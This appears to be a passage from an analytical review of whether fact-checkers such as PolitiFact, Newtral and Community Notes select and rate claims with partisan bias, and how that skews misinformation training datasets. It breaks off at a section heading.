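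The gap between the parties is also wider among the most severe ratings. By Glenn Kessler's own count, Republicans averaged 2.5 Pinocchios and Democrats 2.1 in the first half of 2012, a slight difference that he attributed to the election. But the journalist Chris Mooney analysed more than 300 of Kessler's ratings through 2011 and found that Republicans had received four Pinocchios at twice the Democratic rate. Similarly, in Ostermeier's data, Republicans made 70 percent of the two parties' officeholder statements rated in the three lowest categories, but 85 percent (23 of 27) of those rated Pants on Fire. A dataset builder who keeps only the most clear-cut falsehoods will therefore get false examples that skew more heavily Republican.

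Adair's best-known reply to such tallies came in 2013, after the Center for Media and Public Affairs at George Mason University published another with a three-to-one ratio. He wrote that PolitiFact rates individual statements and does not claim to measure which party lies more. In 2009, however, he had defended PolitiFact's summaries of each politician's ratings by comparing them to the career statistics on the back of a baseball card. The comparison is poor because a batting average includes a player's routine at-bats, whereas PolitiFact's editors choose which of a politician's statements to rate.

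NewsBusters, a conservative site that aims to expose what it considers liberal media bias, has continued the counting by tallying PolitiFact's ratings of named politicians and officials. It counts ratings of Mostly False and below as false, but not Half True. According to its *'Nonpartisan'??* (2025), PolitiFact rated 58 of 68 Republican claims and 9 of 23 Democratic claims false between January and May 2025. The table adds the site's earlier counts and those from its *PARTISAN TILT* (2025) and *Zero Lies!* (2026).

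| Period | Republican claims checked | Republican false share | Democratic claims checked | Democratic false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2024 | 107 | 82% | 75 | 41% |
| October–December 2024 | 40 | 90% | 19 | 63% |
| January–May 2025 | 68 | 85% | 23 | 39% |
| June–October 2025 | 62 | 84% | 21 | 19% |
| January–March 2026 | 32 | 69% | 11 | 0% |

In the first nine months of 2024, under a Democratic president, PolitiFact checked 1.4 Republican claims for every Democratic one. After Trump returned to office, the ratio rose to about three to one. This fits the editors' statement that they check the party in power more. Holding power can't explain the difference in ratings, however, because a larger share of the Republican claims was rated false in every period, whether or not the party was in power.

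Trump doesn't account for the whole gap either. PolitiFact checked him 24 times from January to May 2025 and rated every claim on the false side of its scale. Without those checks, 34 of the other 44 Republican claims from these months were rated on the false side, or 77 percent, still about twice the Democratic share.

NewsBusters is a critic of PolitiFact, but anyone can repeat its count. The numbers look roughly right, although its breakdown of the 23 Democratic ratings adds up to 22. NewsBusters concedes that the count doesn't imply PolitiFact was wrong in any particular case. But its inference from the count to partisan targeting is weak.

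A raw tally can show how large a difference between the parties any single explanation would require. In early 2025, the odds that PolitiFact rated a checked claim false were about nine times as high for Republicans as for Democrats. Suppose that the ratings were fair and that 20 percent of Democrats' statements were false. If PolitiFact selected both parties' claims in the same way, 69 percent of Republicans' statements would have to be false. If the parties were equally truthful instead, PolitiFact's selection ratio (the rate at which it checks false statements divided by the rate for true ones) would have to be nine times as high for Republicans. Neither is easy to believe, so some mixture is more likely, but the tally can't show how much each contributes.

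Critics would have a stronger case if they could list false Democratic claims that PolitiFact had passed over. Graves made this point in 2013, writing that anyone who thinks fact-checkers ignore outrageous Democratic claims needs to argue it on the merits. NewsBusters offers a few possible examples, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's statements about her Native American ancestry, which it says PolitiFact never rated. But a critic's examples are a selected sample too, and a fair test would also need the false Republican claims that PolitiFact missed.

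### Every member of Congress

A tally of published checks leaves out politicians whom fact-checkers never checked. Kevin Greene and colleagues avoided this problem in *Fact checks focus on famous politicians not partisans* by starting from a complete list of members of Congress. For each member, they counted PolitiFact's checks in each year from 2018 to 2021. This gave them 2,170 member-years, split almost evenly between the parties.

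Most members received no checks, and 20 percent of them received 90 percent of the checks. PolitiFact checked Senator Bernie Sanders more often than all the members from 22 states combined. It checked nobody from Arkansas, Nebraska, South Dakota or Wyoming.

The researchers then used linear regression to estimate how the number of checks varied with party, controlling for whether the member was a leader, how often the Associated Press mentioned the member, years in Congress, Facebook followers and posts, and whether PolitiFact had an office in the member's state. They also controlled for how toxic members' Facebook posts were, as scored by a Google tool, and what fraction of the links they shared online went to low-quality news sites.

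Republicans received an estimated 0.03 more checks a year than comparable Democrats, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.16 more. Leaders received about two more checks a year than other members, and members whom the Associated Press mentioned more often also received more. The party estimate changed little when the researchers compared members within the same state and year, used a different type of regression, or reduced the influence of the few members with very many checks.

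The estimated difference between the parties is close to zero, but members received only 0.38 checks a year on average. Relative to that average, the confidence interval runs from about 25 percent fewer checks for Republicans to about 42 percent more. For members of Congress in these years, the study therefore rules out anything like the three-to-one imbalance of 2025, but not a moderate imbalance in either direction.

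The years studied also matter. Several Democratic senators ran for president in 2019 and 2020, and the members with the most checks were Democrats. In 2011 and 2012, by contrast, only the Republicans had a contested primary. Greene and colleagues sensibly accounted for presidential campaigns by classing anyone who had run in 2016 or 2020 as a leader, since candidates attract fact-checkers regardless of party.

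Their controls for online content are harder to interpret. Suppose Republicans shared more links to unreliable sites and PolitiFact checked them more as a result. The regression would attribute the extra checks to the links rather than to party. That is reasonable for testing whether editors treat two politicians with similar link-sharing records the same way, but not for measuring the party balance of a training dataset, which would contain the extra Republican rows whatever caused them. The control probably isn't masking a large party difference here, since the raw counts for the two parties also look similar.

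A bigger limitation for dataset builders is that Congress supplies only a small part of PolitiFact's output. The averages imply about 820 checks of members over the four years. By mid-2025, according to NewsBusters, PolitiFact had checked Trump alone 1,095 times. The study excludes presidents, governors, commentators and viral posts, all of which appear in the corpora that researchers use for training. PolitiFact checked Republicans and Democrats in Congress about equally between 2018 and 2021, but it checked 1.8 times as many Republican as Democratic claims during Obama's first term. These ratios don't conflict, because they cover different speakers in different years.

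Greene and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their conclusion that fact-checkers' selection is unlikely to create partisan bias in measures derived from fact-checks. They counted how many checks each politician received and, as they acknowledged, did not examine the verdicts. Equal numbers of checks don't imply equal selection ratios or similar verdicts. Among the officeholders Ostermeier studied, PolitiFact checked the two parties almost equally, yet the share of claims rated false was more than twice as high for Republicans as for Democrats, counting Half True as true.

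The concentration of checks on a few famous people may matter more for training data than the result about party. If those people supply most of each party's claims, a model that appears to have learned how Republicans or Democrats speak may have learned how those individuals speak. Greene and colleagues warn that a tool built on PolitiFact's data may work poorly on claims by less prominent members.

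### The wording of PolitiFact's articles

In *Politifact Language Audit*, Card, Lin and Smith (2018) looked for differences in how PolitiFact's journalists write about the two parties. They stated in a footnote that their analysis could not detect partisan bias in either the ratings or the choice of statements. Poynter, however, presented the result as academic support against accusations of bias, including selection bias.

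They used about 10,000 articles, mostly from 2010 to 2017, with 1.4 times as many about Republicans as about Democrats. They suggested that PolitiFact's regional partnerships might explain this imbalance, since its partners don't cover Republican and Democratic areas equally. After removing all quotations, they trained a classifier to predict the speaker's party from the journalists' own words.

The classifier was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for always guessing Republican. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as politicians' names, party names, and the words "true" and "false". When the researchers deleted these clues, its accuracy fell to 65 percent. The words that still pointed to a Republican included "claim", "actually" and "however", while those that pointed to a Democrat included "source", "reported" and "statistics". The first group sounds a little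 more sceptical, but Card and colleagues thought this might simply reflect the larger share of false ratings among Republicans, since an article that explains why a claim is wrong will contain more words like "however".

They found no significant difference in the proportion of positive or negative words, and very similar use of hedges such as "might" and "likely". They also applied a model that detects phrases typical of left-wing and right-wing books and magazines, and found slightly more right-wing than left-wing phrasing, even in articles about Democrats.

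Smith told Poynter that the team might have found no systematic difference because there was none, or because its tools weren't powerful enough. PolitiFact had commissioned the work with part of a grant for improving trust in fact-checking, and its executive director, Aaron Sharockman, said that one study of wording shouldn't be given too much weight. The study provides almost no evidence about the choice of claims, because a site could describe every politician in the same neutral prose and still check only one side's doubtful statements.

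### A Spanish fact-checker's ratings by party

Researchers have asked the same questions outside the United States, in systems with more than two main parties. In *Can we detect bias in political fact-checking?*, Fernández-Roldán, Elías and colleagues (2023) studied all 313 fact-checks of Spanish politicians that Newtral published on its website between October 2018 and October 2019. Newtral is a Spanish company that produces a fact-checking segment for national television. It rates claims as True, Half True, Misleading or False.

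| Party | Claims checked | Rated True | Rated False |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSOE (socialist, in government) | 87 | 31% | 33% |
| PP (conservative) | 115 | 17% | 53% |
| Ciudadanos (liberal) | 41 | 10% | 54% |
| Podemos (far left) | 30 | 30% | 43% |
| Vox (far right) | 18 | 6% | 72% |

In a regression on all four ratings, PP, Ciudadanos and Vox each had significantly worse ratings than the PSOE. PP's odds of a worse rating were about twice the PSOE's. Podemos's ratings were only slightly worse, and the difference was not statistically significant.

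They assumed that the mainstream parties are equally accurate, citing a lack of Spanish research on the matter, and so treated the gap between those parties as a first sign of bias. But people disagree about whether the parties are equally accurate. Without that assumption, the regression adds only a test for chance to what Ostermeier's tally established. The PSOE also governed throughout, so the data can't distinguish leniency towards the left from greater caution among politicians in office.

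The same study's interviews with seven journalists, who had written nearly 70 percent of the fact-checks, are more informative about selection. A senior staff member drew up a daily list of political events and assigned journalists to them. Each journalist listened for checkable claims and posted the promising ones on a shared platform, and an editor then chose among them. One journalist said "you're always looking for the lie", though a surprising truth could also be interesting. Another thought Newtral published more fact-checks of false claims because those claims attract more interest. Neither the choice of claims nor the scoring followed detailed written rules.

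Fernández-Roldán and colleagues concluded that Newtral's ratings reflect many loosely governed individual decisions, probably along with some bias that may arise when staff choose claims. Inconsistency alone is a weak explanation for the gap between parties, because random differences in judgement should roughly even out over 313 checks. But they might not even out at Newtral, because its journalists specialised in particular parties or in one side of politics during election campaigns. If the journalist listening to PP is quicker to suspect a falsehood than the one listening to the PSOE, PP will have a higher selection ratio even if neither journalist has a political preference.

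Newtral's shared platform could be used to test this, because it would include claims that the editor turned down. Cage, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, worked with the news agency Agence France-Presse to collect similar records. These cover the stories that the agency's fact-checkers proposed at daily editorial meetings over 18 months, including stories that it never checked. The researchers wanted to measure how fact-checking affects the spread of false news, and did not compare parties. Their records also leave out stories that no journalist proposed, so they miss the first and perhaps largest round of selection.

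### Comparing fact-checkers with one another

Researchers can avoid assuming that parties are equally honest by comparing several fact-checkers that cover the same politicians. Louis-Sidois did this for France. He collected the articles that the country's six main general-interest fact-checkers had published up to July 2021, and identified the political orientation of the people and organisations they checked. All six commit to non-partisanship, but they belong to media outlets with different political leanings.

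Louis-Sidois found that fact-checkers are less likely to check politicians and organisations on their own outlet's side. When they do, they more often pick statements they then rate as correct. Fact-checkers with connections to the government also check the governing party less, whereas PolitiFact says it checks the governing party more. The differences between fact-checkers grow before elections. He repeated the analysis for fact-checkers in the United States and found similar results.

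This comparison is stronger evidence about selection than any tally, because both fact-checkers choose from the same politicians' statements, which have the same base rate of falsehood. Suppose a left-leaning fact-checker rates 40 percent of the socialist claims it checks as false, and a right-leaning one rates 60 percent as false. The odds of a false rating are 0.67 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the right-leaning fact-checker's selection ratio for socialists is 2.25 times as high, whatever the base rate is. The calculation requires the two fact-checkers to give the same claim the same rating, and Andreottola and Louis-Sidois report that French fact-checkers generally do.

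The comparison shows that the two fact-checkers can't both be selecting claims neutrally, but it can't show whether either one is. In the example, the left-leaning one may be sparing the socialists, the right-leaning one may be pursuing them, or both. The party balance of a dataset's true and false examples therefore depends partly on which sites the claims came from, even if every site rates accurately.

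*Elections and fact-checking in Portugal* (Baptista, Jerónimo and colleagues, 2022) appears to contradict this. Baptista and colleagues analysed all 265 fact-checks of national politics that the fact-checkers Polígrafo and Observador published during the 2019 and 2022 election campaigns. About 70 percent of them concerned statements from televised debates. They found no evidence of partisan bias in the choice of statements, and contrasted this result with an earlier version of Louis-Sidois's work.

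The tests of selection compared Polígrafo with Observador, and the 2019 campaign with the 2022 campaign. They would still have found no difference if both fact-checkers had checked only left-wing politicians in both years. Much like the French comparison, they show whether the two fact-checkers diverge, but they can't establish that either is impartial.

Polígrafo and Observador differed somewhat in their left-right balance. Judging by the study's percentages, Polígrafo checked left-wing leaders 60 times and right-wing leaders 63 times, while Observador checked left-wing leaders 40 times and right-wing leaders 25 times. Observador also devoted a significantly larger share of its checks to the socialist prime minister, António Costa. Baptista and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.95 for the difference in left-right balance, which would mean that chance would almost always produce a difference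 at least as large. But their test statistic, 2.78, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.095. They seem to have misplaced the decimal point, and to have done so again when they compared the two campaigns, where 0.67 should be about 0.067. Both corrected values are above the usual significance threshold of 0.05 but close to it, and with only 188 checks of party leaders, the study could easily miss a real difference.

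The researchers also had two coders judge whether each statement favoured the left or the right, and again found no significant difference between the fact-checkers. The coders agreed only moderately on this question, scoring 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. Coding errors of this kind tend to make any real difference between the fact-checkers harder to detect.

In the Portuguese data, statements that favoured the left averaged 3.09 on a six-point scale where higher numbers mean more false, and those that favoured the right averaged 3.53. This difference could easily be chance. The large gap at Newtral is compatible with this result, because the two findings concern different politicians in different countries, and the Portuguese ratings varied so much that only a fairly large gap would have been detectable.

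Louis-Sidois's findings conflict with the conclusion that Greene and colleagues drew from their count, but both sets of data can be right. PolitiFact could check equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats in Congress and still differ from other American fact-checkers in which statements it picks. But if fact-checkers choose more of the correct statements from politicians on their own side, selection biases measures derived from fact-checks, even when the number of checks is equal for each party. Louis-Sidois has the better evidence on this point because he looked at the verdicts as well as the number of checks.

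## Does one party say more false things, judged without fact-checkers' choices?

If researchers could measure how often each party says false things without relying on fact-checkers' choices, they would know how much of the gap in ratings selection has to explain. In early 2025, the odds that a statement rated by PolitiFact was rated false were nine times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, with Half True counted as true. If the odds of falsehood among all statements were three times as high for Republicans, selection would have to account for the remaining factor of three.

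American researchers have mostly studied this question indirectly, by looking at what ordinary social media users share and which stories go viral. Their main results point to more falsehood on the right. But each method has its own selection problem, and most of the evidence concerns people who aren't politicians.

### The news that each side shares

In a 2024 Nature paper, Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues asked why Twitter had suspended more conservatives than liberals. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they randomly sampled 9,000 users from 100,000 who had shared hashtags about the presidential election in October 2020. Half of the sample had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the #Trump2020 users and 4.5 percent of the #VoteBidenHarris2020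 users.

The researchers then looked at the news these users had linked to in the month before the election. They asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). Because critics might suspect fact-checkers of marking down conservative sites, the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate them. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Reason, a libertarian magazine, wrote that the study cast doubt on JD Vance's assumption that political bias explained the disparity in moderation.

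The balanced panels are the best evidence against the charge that the raters were partisan, and the result held even when only Republican laypeople judged the sites, according to MIT Sloan. Raters from both parties could still share other biases. They may have picked up the same opinions of sites from national media, and may distrust unfamiliar sites without having read them.

Balanced raters also can't correct a skewed list of sites. Someone decided which sites counted as hyper-partisan or fake before anyone rated them, and if that list contained more right-wing sites than left-wing ones, the study would detect more right-wing links. A site's rating is also a rough guide to any single article on it. The fourfold figure compares numbers of links, whereas a base rate is the fraction of a person's statements that are false.

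David Rand, one of the researchers, cautioned that these users don't represent Americans in general and that the study covered only one period. But he and his colleagues found similar patterns in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries. In some of these datasets, conservatives shared more claims about COVID-19 that were plainly false, a comparison that doesn't rely on judging a claim by its website. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, examined more than 10 million posts on seven platforms and found that people shared more low-quality news on the right-leaning platforms.

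They also found that a user's low-quality news posts attracted more engagement than the same user's better ones, even on left-leaning platforms. Falsehoods are therefore probably overrepresented among widely seen posts, whichever side they come from.

### Stories that go viral

Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021) summarises a study by Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond of what Americans believe. Every two weeks between January and June 2019, they picked 10 true and 10 false political stories with high engagement on social media. They asked 1,204 adults to judge statements based on the stories, up to 240 per person. A separate group recruited online judged which side each statement would help if it were true.

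| | Helped liberals | Helped conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 65% | 10% |
| False statements | 23% | 46% |

Because the researchers chose equal numbers of true and false stories, the sample can't show what fraction of viral stories were false. It can still be used to compare the sides if the researchers picked both the true stories and the false ones without regard to which side they helped. Of the statements that helped conservatives, 46 were false and 10 were true. Of those that helped liberals, 23 were false and 65 were true. The odds of being false were therefore 13 times as high for statements that helped conservatives, a larger gap than in PolitiFact's 2025 ratings.

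That figure is weak evidence of how honest politicians are, because a story can help a party even if no one in the party told it. One of the true statements was that government inspectors had found extreme overcrowding in Texas migrant facilities. It helped liberals partly because a Republican was president, and accurate reporting on a government's failures generally helps its opponents. The same study under a Democratic president might have found more true stories that helped conservatives. The comparison also depends on how the researchers found their false stories, since any taken from fact-checking sites would reflect those sites' choices.

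The participants' beliefs are even less direct evidence of what politicians say. Both sides tended to believe stories that favoured them. For example, 41 percent of Republicans and 2 percent of Democrats called a false story about Hillary Clinton and uranium "definitely true". Conservatives were slightly more likely to hold false beliefs even after the researchers accounted for the mix of stories, and Garrett said their data couldn't explain the difference.

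### Posts that opposing users agree are misleading

Community Notes, the correction system on X, gets closer to judging individual claims. Users who think a post is misleading write a note explaining why, and other users vote on whether the note is helpful. The platform's "bridging" algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past votes, and X displays a note only if it wins support from people who usually disagree.

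Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analysed 218,382 English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred the party of each post's author from the accounts that person followed. If this left doubt, they used a language model to read the person's recent posts.

| | Republican posts | Democratic posts | Ratio |
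|---|---|---|---|
| Notes proposed | about 131,100 | about 87,200 | 1.5 |
| Fraction rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% | 1.5 |
| Notes rated helpful | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.3 |

About half of the gap comes from the choice of posts to flag and half from the votes on the notes. The size of the gap depends somewhat on how the researchers identified party. The ratio was 2.3, but it fell to 1.7 or 2.1 when they used only one of their two methods based on whom people follow.

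Republicans could receive more notes because they post more. To test this, the researchers drew a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts containing the word "the". Democrats wrote more of them, although the Republican share had grown considerably since Elon Musk bought the platform. This is a reasonable check on the number of posts, but most posts make no political claim and many have hardly any readers. A better comparison would count factual claims that a similar number of people saw.

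Critics also object that Democrats may be more eager to report their opponents, and a blog post on Science 2.0 raises the possibility that they do it as "political gamesmanship". Renault and colleagues reply that the bridging algorithm should reduce such an imbalance, because frivolous notes wouldn't win support from both sides. But the Republican share rose from 60 percent of posts with proposed notes to 70 percent of posts with notes rated helpful.

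The reply addresses frivolous notes but not missing ones. If more Democrats than Republicans write notes, they may accurately flag many misleading Republican posts, with agreement from both sides, while similar Democratic posts go unflagged. We can't tell from the votes how many misleading posts received no note. Extra notes from keener Democrats would normally be weaker and fail more often, so the higher success rate of notes on Republican posts is some evidence of a real difference between the parties. But it doesn't establish the size of that difference, for the same reason that PolitiFact's ratings can't.

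The system also leaves most disputes unresolved. Most proposed notes never receive enough ratings for a verdict, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), and the algorithm blocks others because their early ratings split sharply along ideological lines. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied all 1.9 million notes rated by March 2025 and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2026). In the period that Renault and colleagues studied, users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 reached helpful status. Some of the rest were surely bad notes, but some may have been accurate notes that his supporters wouldn't endorse, and the same can happen to notes on Republican politicians. The approved notes therefore probably underrepresent the contested partisan claims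 that make up much of PolitiFact's work.

The choice of topics does not fully explain the gap. Among posts with helpful notes, Republicans wrote 82 percent of those about health, 73 percent of those about politics and 64 percent of those about the economy, the topic with the smallest gap. A critic might say that official opinion on health was slanted in these years, but health accounted for only 8 percent of the posts on which users proposed notes.

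These results describe the system before automated accounts began writing notes. Between September 2025 and March 2026, AI writers produced 7.4 percent of all notes, and R Street found that users rated 18 percent of these helpful, more than double the rate for notes by people. Software now affects which posts receive scrutiny, so the ratio of 2.3 may no longer hold.

### From users to politicians

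Results about users carry over to politicians only if politicians resemble the people who follow them. Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, found some resemblance by scoring users on the PolitiFact records of the politicians and other public figures they followed. Users who followed people with worse records shared lower-quality news, as judged by fact-checkers and by politically balanced crowds, and this held after controlling for users' estimated ideology. If PolitiFact's ratings reflected only its staff's partisan preferences, they shouldn't predict differences among users with similar politics, so the ratings probably contain real information about individuals. But they still come from claims that PolitiFact chose, so they can't independently measure the gap between the parties.

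In *When Do Parties Lie?*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) studied 32 million tweets sent between 2017 and 2022 by 8,198 members of parliament in 26 countries, including the United States. They matched 582,148 links in these tweets to ratings of the linked outlets' factual reliability, mostly from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and averaged the ratings for each of 177 parties. They then compared the parties using a regression that accounted for differences between countries.

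Parties that were both right-wing and populist linked to less reliable outlets, but right-wing parties in general and populist parties in general did not. Among non-populist parties, position on the left-right scale made no significant difference. Radical-right parties linked to the least reliable outlets of any party family, although their difference from conservative parties wasn't statistically significant. These results are a reason not to assume that a gap between Republicans and Democrats holds between right and left everywhere, or between the same two parties in every decade.

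Nobody selected these politicians' tweets for seeming doubtful, which is a large advantage over a tally of fact-checks. But the outlet ratings covered only about a fifth of the links to sites other than social media. They also came from professional raters with no balanced panel as a check, so the objection about slanted raters still applies. The researchers had someone who didn't know the outlets' ratings read 250 of the linked articles, and most of those from low-rated outlets were misleading or false. The researchers did not assess the politicians' own words.

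The Czech fact-checking group Demagog.cz checks every factual statement in the political debates it chooses. Lenka Chudomelová explained in Radio Prague International's *Demagog.cz and the art of political fact-checking* that the group does this so that nobody can accuse it of picking only false claims. Within a debate, the selection ratio is therefore 1 for every party, and the false share equals the base rate among verifiable statements. Selection remains in which debates the group checks and which politicians appear in them.

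CNN Prima NEWS used Demagog.cz's data to compare Czech party leaders who wanted to be prime minister. The three with the most false or misleading statements were Tomio Okamura of the far-right SPD, the Communist leader Vojtěch Filip, and Andrej Babiš, the prime minister at the time and leader of the populist movement ANO. Demagog.cz had rated 92 of Okamura's 294 statements false and 57 misleading, or about half. Filip's place among the three fits poorly with a simple division between left and right. Chudomelová declined to rank the parties, saying that the differences are much more between individuals and that a false rating may only mean a politician used old statistics.

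### How much selection would have to explain

None of these studies gives a base rate for Republican or Democratic politicians, but their ratios allow a rough calculation. The table divides the gap in PolitiFact's ratings by several possible real differences between the parties. Assuming the ratings are accurate, the result is how many times higher PolitiFact's selection ratio would have to be for Republicans than for Democrats to explain the rest of the gap. The figures for Obama's first term count Half True as false, and those for 2025 count it as true.

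| Republican odds of a false statement, relative to Democratic odds | Obama's first term | January–May 2025 | January–May 2025, without Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 1.75 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| 1.7 times | 1.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 2.3 times | 0.8 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 4 times | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The figures of 1.7 and 2.3 come from Community Notes, and the figure of 4 comes from the links that users shared in 2020. Even the smallest could account for the whole gap in Obama's first term. But all three date from after Trump's rise, and nobody has shown that they apply to the Republican politicians of 2010.

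In 2025, none of them is large enough. Even if the real difference were 2.3, PolitiFact would still have needed a selection ratio nearly four times as high for Republicans, or about twice as high without Trump. A selection ratio can differ this much without partisan intent, for example if one party's falsehoods are easier to spot. Republican politicians may also differ from Democratic ones by more than their supporters do, in which case selection would account for less of the gap. PolitiFact checked so few Democratic claims in those months that a few different verdicts would change the 2025 figures considerably.

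Fact-checking may also change the base rates of false statements. Italian politicians studied by Mattozzi and colleagues became more careful after being fact-checked. If American politicians respond the same way, PolitiFact's heavier checking of Republicans in 2025 would have lowered their base rate, and even a perfect count of their false statements would understate how many they would have made without the checking.

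## When two fact-checkers rate the same claim, do they agree?

The calculations so far have assumed that fact-checkers' ratings are accurate. There is no authoritative set of correct verdicts for political claims, so researchers usually test the ratings by comparing two organisations' verdicts on the same claims.

Published estimates of agreement between fact-checkers range from nearly 100 percent to a level that one researcher considered unacceptable in social science. Much of that range comes from different definitions of "the same claim" and "the same verdict". Users of the data sometimes take high agreement for granted. For example, *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023), which compares two groups of Twitter users who correct other people's posts, cites earlier work for the statement that professional fact-checkers show "a very high level of agreement".

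### Agreement beyond chance

Two fact-checkers who call most claims false will often agree even if neither looks at the evidence. Suppose each rates 85 percent of claims false and 15 percent true. If their ratings were unrelated, both would choose "false" for 72.25 percent of claims (0.85 × 0.85) and "true" for 2.25 percent (0.15 × 0.15), so they would agree on 74.5 percent of claims by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

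*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

If these two fact-checkers agree on 90 percent of claims, kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 0 would mean that they agree no more often than expected by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters more as true ratings become rarer. Wack and Warren found that true verdicts across 39 organisations fell from 13 percent of output in 2015–2018 to 5 percent in 2022–2024. Two fact-checkers who each rate 5 percent of claims true and put the rest in one other category would agree 90.5 percent of the time by chance. Agreement of 90 percent would then be slightly worse than chance, and 95 percent would give a kappa of only 0.47.

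Ordinary kappa also treats a disagreement between False and Mostly False the same as one between False and True, so a kappa for six ratings isn't comparable with a kappa for two labels.

### Five comparisons

The highest agreement rates come from Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher who studied television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* breaks down the results for PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. At least two of the three checked 53 claims in 2008 and 97 in 2012. They agreed 95 to 100 percent of the time, depending on which of them had checked the claim, which works out to about three disagreements across the 150 claims.

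However, Poynter (2017) pointed out that Amazeen treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same, so one Pinocchio from the Post and Pants on Fire from PolitiFact would count as agreement. She said she did this because the two scales don't correspond consistently. Her reason is sensible, but combining the ratings makes agreement easy to reach if nearly every checked claim has something wrong with it. If two fact-checkers each faulted 98 percent of the claims, they would agree 96 percent of the time by chance, and 98 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.49. The published percentages don't show how many claims the fact-checkers found accurate.

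In *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), the political scientist Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact's and the Washington Post's ratings of candidates' statements from the 2016 campaign. Two people read the titles of 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 Post articles and found 77 pairs that they judged to be about the same statement. According to *FACTors* (2025), the two organisations gave the same verdict on 49 of these, or 64 percent. They agreed fairly often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements around Half True and Mostly False.

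Lim's 2017 draft was harsher. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, reported "little agreement" and a kappa of 0.52, which Lim called much lower than social scientists accept. The published abstract omits both the phrase and the number. The draft also used a smaller sample, given as 71 matches in its tables and as 65 or 70 elsewhere.

Headlines about Lim's draft focused on its finding that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter checked the draft's tables and found no statement that one organisation had rated true and the other false. Lim had divided each five-step scale into a true side and a false side, with Half True and Two Pinocchios counted as true, and had called two ratings opposite if they fell on different sides. Poynter counted 15 such pairs, seven of which were only one step apart, such as Half True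 from PolitiFact and Three Pinocchios from the Post.

"Completely opposite" was therefore a bad description. But the other eight pairs must have been two or three steps apart, which is too far for a fuzzy boundary between ratings to explain. A dataset builder who counts Half True as true splits PolitiFact's scale where Lim did, so for about one in five of these statements, the label would depend on which organisation's rating the builder copied.

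*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compares PolitiFact's ratings with the Washington Post's database of Trump's first-term statements. The Post tried to log every false or misleading statement he made, and recorded more than 30,000. The researchers searched the database for 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, looking for entries with similar wording, the same topic and a date within three days. They found matches for 77 percent. For 109 statements, they could compare PolitiFact's rating with the number of Pinocchios the Post gave, and the two correlated moderately, at 0.45.

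The Post and PolitiFact agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the Post's ratings of statements that PolitiFact rated Half True looked close to random. For example, Trump's remark that he had won awards for environmental protection got four Pinocchios from the Post and Half True from PolitiFact. He had once received a personal award for donating land in New York State after failing to build a golf course on it.

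Markowitz and colleagues also reported nearly complete agreement on whether statements were true or false. Their data could hardly have shown anything else, because the database they received held only statements that the Post had already faulted with two to four Pinocchios. To look for conflicts, they searched it for the exact wording of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, and found one of them. That search was stricter than the one they used for the 513 statements, so it could have missed others. But leaving out accurate statements narrows the range of ratings, which tends to lower a correlation, so 0.45 may understate how well the two scales match overall.

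In the largest comparison, *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023), Lee, Xiong and colleagues collected 11,639 Snopes articles and 10,710 PolitiFact articles from January 2016 to August 2022 and used software to pair claims with similar wording. Of the 749 pairs, 521 (69.6 percent) had identical ratings once False and Pants on Fire were counted as the same rating. The researchers read the other 228 pairs and concluded that only one was a real contradiction.

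In *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, Marietta, Barker and Bowser reached the most pessimistic conclusion, that fact-checking is of limited use to citizens deciding which version of a disputed reality to believe. Instead of matching claims, they read what PolitiFact, the Post and FactCheck.org had published on three disputed questions: whether climate change is real, how much influence racism has, and what the national debt leads to. As Lee and colleagues summarise the results, the three fact-checkers agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism.

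| Study | What they compared | How they matched claims | What counted as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazeen | 150 claims in campaign ads | by hand | accurate, or inaccurate to any degree | 95–100% |
| Marietta and colleagues | fact-checks on three topics | by topic only | similar questions and answers | substantial differences |
| Lim | 77 candidate statements | by hand, from article titles | same step on a five-step scale | 64% |
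| Markowitz and colleagues | 109 Trump statements | by hand, from wording, topic and date | correlation between ratings | 0.45 |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 pairs of claims | by software | identical rating | 69.6%, or all but one pair after adjustment |

### Why the conclusions differ

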